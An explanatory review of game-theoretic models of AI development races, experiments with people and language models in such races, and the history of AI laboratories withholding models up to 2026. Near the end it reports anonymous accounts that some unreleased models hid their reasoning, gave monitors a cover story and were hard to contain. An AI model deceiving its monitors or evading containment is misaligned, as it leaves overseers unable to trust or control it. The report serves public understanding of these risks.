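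Emery-Xu and colleagues keep capability, safety, the score and enmity as they were in the 2013 model, but limit the race to two teams and use a logistic contest function instead of guaranteeing victory to the team with the higher score. If the teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in score raises a team's chance to 55% at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring team's chance approaches 100%, as in the 2013 model.

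Decisiveness (m) is high when people know how to turn resources into results. The 2022 draft applies this to AI. If progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, the team with the most computing power will probably win, and m is high. If progress depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, m is low.

Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, most clearly when two teams know that they are equally capable. If one team trims its safety s by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which raises its expected payoff by es × mε/4, where e is enmity. The cut also lowers that payoff by ε/2, because the team wins half the time. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me). In the 2013 model, such teams would take no precautions. With luck included and an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety of 0.11 if m is 20, 0.32 if m is 7 and 0.56 if m is 4, and they choose complete safety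 once m falls to about 2.2.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager had noticed that leading AI laboratories published their capabilities and still funded safety research, which the 2013 model cannot easily explain. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that when the path of a technology is even moderately uncertain, teams that know they are close will not start a dangerous race to the bottom. The numbers behind this claim are less reassuring. At m = 4, where a lead of 0.5 still wins 88% of the time, two evenly matched rivals with an enmity of 0.9 run a 44% risk of disaster, which is far below certain disaster but still more than most people would call safe.

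### The reversal near m = 6

Disclosure can show two rivals that they are far apart, so the leader has no need to hurry. It can also show them that they are close, which gives both a reason to cut corners. Which effect is stronger on average, across randomly drawn pairs of rivals, depends on how decisive the race is. The main figure in the 2023 paper plots this for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In the table below, the private and public risks at m = 4 and m = 7 come from calculations in the 2022 draft, and the other entries follow from the two models' formulas.

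| Probability of disaster (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9) | m = 4 | m = 7 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Teams know only themselves | 36% | 45% | 49% |
| Teams know both capabilities | 31% | 47% | 49% |

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6, and riskier above it. Luck has two opposing effects on danger. It lets weaker teams win more often, and weaker teams take more risks. But it also means that cutting corners improves a team's chances less, so teams become more careful. Under public knowledge, the most reckless teams in a decisive race are those that can see they are almost level. Without luck, a small cut in safety would decide which of them wins. With a little luck, the result is close to a coin toss whatever they do, so they quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, the danger comes mostly from weak teams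 that don't know whether anyone is near them. A little luck hardly changes their reasoning, so their safety improves more slowly as luck increases.

The crossing at 6 depends on the values used in the figure, which happen to favour the argument. Without luck, private and public knowledge carry almost exactly the same risk at μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, so the ranking was easy to reverse. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness is much stronger at e = 1 and μ = 4, where public knowledge adds nearly 15 percentage points of risk, and the figure doesn't show how much luck would be needed to cancel that increase. Emery-Xu and colleagues have established that luck can reverse the ranking, but not that it usually does.

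The results for private and public knowledge in the table differ by at most five points. Decisiveness matters far more, and so does whether teams have any information at all. In the no-information race, the model's formula gives complete safety up to a decisiveness of about 4.8.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which nobody knows even their own strength is never riskier than one in which each team privately knows its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of being the weaker team and no special reason to gamble, but learning that it is weak gives it a reason. The draft also states that ignorance is never riskier than public knowledge, but supports this with graphs for selected values rather than a proof. For races without luck, the 2013 formulas are enough to confirm the claim.

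No policy could put this result into practice, because a laboratory can't be kept from finding out how good it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat total ignorance as a lower limit on what real competitors know. The result still suggests that tests and benchmarks could make a race less safe by showing a struggling developer how good it is, even if no rival sees the scores.

They advise favouring disclosure while a technology is young and its path uncertain, and being more wary of it near the end, when everyone can see what has to be done. They also warn that hype presenting progress as certain can itself do harm, because a team that believes the race is decisive will cut corners whether or not it is. Following this advice requires some idea of m, which the paper infers only loosely, from how confident people sounded. In their Forum post, they caution readers against relying too heavily on any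 one model, including their own.

### When the losers can cause a disaster too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also question whether only the winner is dangerous. A developer that comes second may keep testing its own system, and an accident there could hurt everyone. In their model, the winner's precautions make up a share γ of overall safety, and the loser's make up the rest. Setting γ = 1 gives the original model, and at γ = 0.5 the two developers' precautions matter equally.

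Teams become less careful as the loser's share grows, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. Carbon emissions are similar, since each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. For teams that know nothing, the safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). At an enmity of e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55, which would lower the teams' safety in the no-luck column of the table above from 0.8 to 0.44 and raise the probability of disaster from 20% to 56%. In the simulations for public knowledge, disaster also becomes more likely as the loser's share grows. Losers also tend to be weaker teams, which were already taking more risks.

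This changes who most needs encouragement to be careful. If only the winner can do harm, the worry is that a desperate team that is behind will win by luck. Strong teams have a new reason to neglect safety if losers can do harm as well. In their Forum post, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore suggest directing incentives at strong teams, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

In a last variation, competitors differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, by analogy with research on wartime casualties. In their model, a democracy takes more risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners itself.

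### Four cases from history

The table below gives the risk that Emery-Xu and colleagues assign to each of their four historical examples. It is the risk taken by the competitor that was behind, or thought it was.

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private knowledge** | Low: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High: the missile race |
| **Public knowledge** | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

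The historical record makes three of these more doubtful than the table suggests. Under the fourth, the treaty, most countries open their nuclear work to inspection and get help with civilian nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the skill to develop a bomb but chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a race was pointless because the gap between such countries and the nuclear powers was wide and well known.

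That account of the treaty is reasonable, but the model doesn't predict it. In the model, a team with almost no chance of winning chooses a safety of about 1/m + (1 − e) if the leader is completely safe. At m = 6 and an enmity (e) of 0.9, that is 0.27, whereas two evenly matched teams would each choose 0.37. The trailing team therefore takes more risk than an evenly matched one, and the race is safe only because the trailing team almost never wins. Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the race, which the model doesn't allow. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this option among the things a better model should include.

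They also use the atomic bomb to show decisiveness rising during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would finish, and they were hiding results they would once have published. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain the secrecy and haste without any change in decisiveness.

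### What the models take for granted

In both models, each team sets its safety level once, before the race and at the same time as its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a race to the bottom, but their equations don't include time, so Fudenberg and Koh class the model as static. Fudenberg and Koh's own model is one of several in which a race unfolds over time. In such a race, a team that can see what its rival did earlier can reward restraint and respond to recklessness. People playing repeated rounds in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's conduct as well as to their own position, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

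Both models assign each team a capability it cannot change, so a team that gets bad news can react only by changing its safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that races are too short for a state to raise its military budget much. They concede that a state can shift money towards the technology, as the United States did with the atomic bomb from 1942. A real competitor that learns it is behind may hire more people or buy more computers without changing its safety work, or it may give up. Disclosure can also speed up a rival, as the bombing of Hiroshima did, so a lead that was wide enough for the leader to relax before an announcement may be narrower afterwards.

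In these models, no catastrophe is worse than the worst defeat. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory and a catastrophe are both worth 0. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this limit and allows a catastrophe to be worse than victory is good. It also uses a logistic contest, with uncertainty measured as 1/m. States choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states are equally strong, losing is worth 0 to both and m is 10, neither will break a mutual pause as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If m is 5, 0.8 times is enough. A larger role for luck favours restraint in this model too, but how much the states fear a catastrophe matters at least as much.

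In both papers, public knowledge is always true, so a team can't bluff and nobody can misjudge a rival. Even under private knowledge, teams know the correct range of capabilities and the correct odds. Neither case describes the American Air Force, which overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. The 2013 formula gives a rough idea of how much damage a false belief can do. With an enmity of 0.9 and a true lead of 0.6, a leader that knows the truth chooses a safety of 0.67. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.22, and the probability of disaster rises from 33% to 78%. Better information would help this leader a great deal, but neither paper's comparison of private and public knowledge includes that benefit.

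The models also give teams no choice about disclosure. They compare a world in which all capabilities are public with one in which none are, averaged over every gap that might occur. This is closest to the position of a regulator who must write a rule before knowing who is ahead. Teams that can choose will disclose selectively. In the 2013 model the leader's payoff is Δ/e and the second team's is (1 − e)Δ/e, up to the point where the leader is completely safe. Unless enmity is at its maximum, both teams do better when the gap is wide and both know it, so they would publish proof of a wide gap and keep quiet about a narrow one. But a rival that understands this will take silence as a sign that the race is close, and may start cutting corners even though no one has disclosed anything. Ding models disclosure as a choice of this kind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and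 spying as the first extensions their model needs.

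## Being found out and falling behind: population models and experiments, 2019–2026

The models from 2013 to 2023 assume that developers calculate their best safety level from the odds. Another group of models, drawing on evolutionary game theory, assumes that developers copy whatever strategy has worked. These developers need to see how well others have done, but they don't need to know a rival's strength.

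### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of W rounds between two developers from a larger population. Safe developers pay a cost c each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a speed s greater than 1, so they finish in W/s rounds. Each round, the two developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they tie.

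An unsafe developer may be found out, in which case nobody uses its product that round and a safe rival gets the whole market. Separately, a disaster may wipe out everything the developer has earned, including the prize. The table gives one round's payoffs, before any disaster, for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Payoff in one round | No chance of being found out | 50% chance of being found out |
|---|---|---|
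| Safe, against a safe rival | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 2 | 1.5 |

If an unsafe developer can't be found out, it gets 1.5/2.5 of a market worth 4, or 2.4, when its rival is safe. The safe developer gets the other 1.6 and spends 1 on safety, leaving 0.6. A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. With a 50% chance of being found out, the unsafe developer's average falls to 1.2, and its safe rival's rises to 1.8 because the safe developer gets the whole market half the time.

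Developers occasionally compare their average payoff with another developer's and may switch to that developer's strategy. In most of the simulations, the probability of switching is 73% if the other developer's payoff is 10 higher and 50% if the payoffs are equal. Roughly, a strategy spreads if it has a higher average payoff than the alternative against an even mix of the two.

### Short races, where exposure hardly matters

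In a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per round, so market income is negligible by comparison. Two safe developers finish together and average 50 each per round. An unsafe developer needs only 67 rounds, so beating a safe one is worth 150 per round, before allowing for the risk of disaster.

| Average prize per round | 20% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
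| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, unsafe conduct spreads and leaves developers better off, so a rule that made them all safe would deprive them of the benefit of speed. At 60%, unsafe conduct still spreads, but each developer gets a payoff of 30 instead of the 50 they would get if all were safe. At 90%, safe conduct spreads without a regulator.

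In general, when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, developers do better if they all act safely, but safe conduct spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5 these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps developers only when the risk is between them. With five developers in a race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer can beat all the others.

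The probability of being found out appears in neither formula. A developer that is found out loses one round's income but can still win the race. Han and colleagues also try a version in which it loses many later rounds' income, and this makes no difference in a short race. They don't consider disqualifying it from the prize, which would work like an additional risk of disaster. If the risk of disaster is 60%, a further 45% chance of disqualification would be enough to make safe conduct spread. Publicity alone would therefore do little in a short race, and a regulator would need the power to stop an unsafe developer from winning.

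These thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so even when a disaster also hurts the rival, the model counts no harm to anyone outside the race. Preventing a 20% risk of disaster counts as harmful in this model, which makes sense if the disaster is a failed product or a bankrupt company, but not if it kills bystanders.

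### Long races, where exposure decides the outcome

If the prize is very distant, developers depend on their market income, and the chance of being found out matters a great deal. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%. If unsafe developers can't be found out, they average 0.96 against a safe rival and 0.8 against an unsafe one, while safe developers average 1 and 0.6. In an even mix of the two, unsafe developers average slightly more (0.88 compared with 0.8), so unsafe conduct spreads, although two safe developers would each do better than two unsafe ones. A 50% chance of being found out lowers the unsafe payoffs to 0.48 and 0.6 and raises the safe payoff against an unsafe rival to 1.8, so safe conduct spreads instead.

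Developers can also police each other. One strategy in the model starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, which requires seeing what that move was. With no outside exposure, developers who are always safe can resist unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above 64%, while those who copy can do so when it is above 25%. Copying doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead.

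More exposure can leave developers worse off. With a 20% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of being found out, safe conduct spreads, but two unsafe developers would average 1.2 each, compared with 1 for two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less, because safety rules would suppress useful innovation. But the gain has little to do with innovation, because the market is worth 4 per round however fast developers go, and they gain only what they save by skipping safety work.

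Audits, whistle-blowers and disclosure laws could all raise the chance that an unsafe developer is found out. In this model, safe developers are never accused by mistake. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), news coverage damages the reputations of unsafe developers, but the coverage can be wrong. Safe development fails to spread if coverage is too unreliable, or if following the news or working safely costs too much.

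### Developers in unequal networks

In the original model, any developer can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers in networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change on a grid where every developer has four neighbours. But when a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in short races, including many where it would otherwise spread and leave developers worse off.

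This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub. At a 60% risk of disaster, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour but only 30 once that neighbour copies it, while a safe hub earns 50 from each neighbour that copies it. The advantage depends on hubs running more races and so earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, the network behaves almost like the grid.

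A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by making a few well-connected developers commit to safety. In short races, this greatly reduces unsafe conduct where such conduct is harmful, and reduces it more gradually where developers benefit from speed. In long races, one committed developer at the largest hub usually leads the whole population to act safely, even when developers would earn more by taking risks.

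These results may not apply to the leading AI companies, since there are only a handful and most compete with all the others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also objects that existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything and neglect the social context of AI development, in which laboratories can, for instance, share safety benchmarks or jointly test systems.

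### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested a version of this race on people. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, with the payoffs in the first column of the first table above. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

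Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

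Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time, with a standardised difference of 0.03. People's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about 0.3 standard deviations) that was barely significant.

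The population model predicts a much sharper response. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. It comes close to the human results only if success has little influence on what players copy. Its thresholds therefore predict poorly what people will do, although they may still show the direction of the incentives.

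The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. In one, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. But the researchers' planned regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, gives an odds ratio of only 1.3, just short of significance (p = 0.057).

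The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, and the title of the experiment overstates the results. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.11). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, because an Unsafe move covers 1.5 steps and a Safe move covers 1.

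### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models differed far more from one another than the groups of people did.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
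| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, barely predicted this model's. Claude Sonnet 5 did respond mainly to its opponent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the population model than to people.

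Position had no consistent effect in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when its instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead in the first place. In the two-player race, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

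It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. The models' choices in the game are therefore weak evidence about how people or companies would behave in a race.

### What visible rankings do

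Every participant in the July experiment could see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made people more careful. The stakes were also small. A setback cost a winner a few pounds at most and hurt nobody else, whereas an AI company's mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Older experiments varied what competitors could see, though not in AI races. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, had people in groups of five guess whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. People could turn over only 100 cards in each part of the game, so using fewer per guess was riskier but allowed more guesses. Those paid by rank took fewer risks than those paid for their own score when people knew nothing about the others,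 but more when people could see the others' scores and risk-taking. Seeing only how much risk the others took didn't lead competitors to imitate them.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, found a similar effect in a contest where the best strategy was not to gamble at all. Students in groups of four could bet up to 100 units on a lottery, and whoever had the most afterwards won a cash prize. They bet 37 units on average when they learned nothing about the winner, and 51 when they learned the winner's total after each round. The share who bet everything rose from 12% to 30%. Students who learned the winner's total saw bets that had paid off, but not the more common ones that had failed.

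The effect of rankings also depends on who is competing. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings led underperforming professionals to take more risks, but affected students only when prizes depended on rank. If managers of AI companies react like the professionals, a public ranking of capabilities could push companies near the bottom to take more risks even if it doesn't affect their income. A public record of safety failures, by contrast, can drive customers away from an unsafe company without revealing to rivals who is ahead.

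## How AI laboratories came to withhold their work, 2017–2026

In 2017 the leading AI companies published most of their research. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented new work at conferences, sometimes with the code, partly to attract talented researchers, who preferred employers that let them build reputations by publishing. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their most capable models to themselves, and outsiders knew about these models mainly from announcements, leaks and a few inspections.

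### Different kinds of openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* made much of the case for laboratories withholding their work. He treated openness as several separate choices, since a developer can publish its goals without its code. He judged each by whether it would help people build AI that does what its designers intend, and whether it would help ensure that whoever controls AI uses it for the common good.

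| What a developer shares | What Bostrom expected |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use and probably faster progress at first, but a closer race later, in which the leader can't afford to pause |
| Data | No separate verdict, but if everyone has the same algorithms, data and computing power decide who leads |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, provided they don't give away much else |
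| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may speed up |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good, because rivals have more reason to trust each other |

Bostrom worried most about shared science and code. If the safety work on a finished system takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes an AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. And if many developers are close to the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without safeguards. In the 2013 race model, which he helped write, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions when the capability gap is small.

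He also saw benefits in letting outsiders examine the work. A team gets constant feedback on what its system can do but much less on whether it is safe. It can therefore fool itself more easily about safety, so outside critics are especially useful on that question. Shared code also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI.

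Bostrom thought a developer might publish freely while advanced AI was far off, since those early results would have spread anyway by the time they mattered, and stop publishing later. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not really promised to share the benefits.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It looked for misuse at each stage and reported no strong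 evidence of any.

The rarity of misuse doesn't show whether the delay helped, since misuse might have been just as rare after an immediate release. The delay was also hard to enforce. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size and a long account of its training, but it offered access over the internet instead of releasing the model. This let it cut off abusive users and charge for use.

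OpenAI withheld far more from its GPT-4 report of March 2023. It published test scores but not the model's size, hardware, training data, training method or the computing power used, citing competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research openly.

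OpenAI had considered whether the launch would make rivals hurry, and had consulted forecasters. They predicted that waiting another six months or publicising the model less would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety work and did not wait six more. Although OpenAI withheld its method, the launch showed rivals that such a model was possible.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM got 95 and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The drop exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. Ranking only the companies scored in every edition gives a fairer comparison. AlgeriaTech's *The Most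 Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that, among these six companies, Meta and OpenAI went from first and second in 2023 to last and second-last in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four companies selling mainly to businesses score about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because businesses are better placed than consumers to insist on answers. Releasing a model's weights, the final values of its parameters, does not guarantee transparency. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which all release weights, are among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact.

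### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, along with its weights and a paper on the method. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and hidden the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

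DeepSeek had given plenty of notice of R1. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and on 26 December it published V3, the model on which it built R1. In the accompanying report, DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, the figure that later alarmed investors, and said that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote afterwards that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier.

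Many Americans had assumed that their lead was longer. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had put it at two or three years, and US officials had restricted chip exports to China to preserve it. After R1, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. Investors had assumed that AI companies would need ever more of Nvidia's expensive chips. On 27 January, a week after R1's release and a month after the cost figure became public, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

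The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call. The comparison is apt in one respect, since American officials had also received warnings before Sputnik that most of the public had not noticed. It is harder to show that R1 set off a burst of activity like the one that followed Sputnik.

| Response in 2025 | Reason to link it to R1 | Reason for doubt |
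|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January | Sam Altman, its chief executive, had praised R1 four days earlier and promised to bring some releases forward | OpenAI had announced in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January |
| OpenAI released open-weight models in August | Altman said in January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source | More than six months had passed, and other companies were also releasing weights |
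| Large American companies spent more on data centres | Executives had a new competitor to worry about | Microsoft and Meta had announced large increases before the market fell |
| The US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April | Officials were discussing this in the days after the market fell | The previous administration had considered it too |

The clearest official reactions were to DeepSeek's app, which had become popular after R1's release. By early February, Italy's data-protection authority had ordered it blocked, and Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices.

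None of this shows that a company cut its safety work because of R1. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release quickly, but that pressure came from several rivals. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. This gave OpenAI a new reason to be careful about what it released.

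### How far ahead the internal models are

A rival cannot distil a model it has no way of using. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company was withholding another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Scattered evidence from 2026 suggests that internal models can be about six months ahead of public ones. In August, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* cited the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Anthropic had finished training a model in February but still not formally launched it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team became so much more productive that it brought some plans forward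 by six months. That second figure describes a product schedule, though, and a team can speed up for other reasons.

A delay conceals more capability when models are improving faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and found that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. As a hypothetical example, a six-month delay hides a difference of about 1.8 times if a measure of ability doubles every seven months, and a fourfold difference if it doubles every three months.

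Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

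Someone who saw only the public models could have missed the acceleration because, as Mowshowitz explains, the public record was consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress. Adding the internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The increase is small compared with METR's range, so the internal models are better evidence that progress has sped up than of how much.

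Anthropic also told different audiences slightly different things. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement wasn't false, but it made the company seem further from a twofold speed-up than it probably was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

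By November some employees doubted that their companies could safely release the newest models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some people wanted to stop training new ones.

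Mills's sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, so the report is better evidence of what employees feared than of the size of the gap. It also doesn't contradict METR's finding of low risk, because METR was reviewing models from July. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Recent events support this. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

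The gap between companies' internal models and the ones they release may well grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would distil their best models into cheaper ones for sale and keep the originals. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains that preparing a model for the public takes work on safeguards, legal questions and features that are useless for AI research. He sees little reason for a company to do that work if it expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

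The participants who expected wider release mentioned pressures against secrecy. Companies need revenue, employees leak milestones, and the industry likes to boast about what its models can do.

### The dispute over secret development

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for locking down laboratories in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American companies guarded their model weights and research ideas so poorly that China could easily steal them. His strongest argument extends Bostrom's worry about published code to theft. A developer that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a dangerous system, but it loses that time overnight if a rival steals the model.

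Better security would protect weights more reliably than ideas. DeepSeek worked out much of how o1 reasoned in only a few months, without needing to break into OpenAI. A company can also secure its weights and still tell the public what its models can do, so Aschenbrenner's argument for security doesn't support hiding dangerous capabilities.

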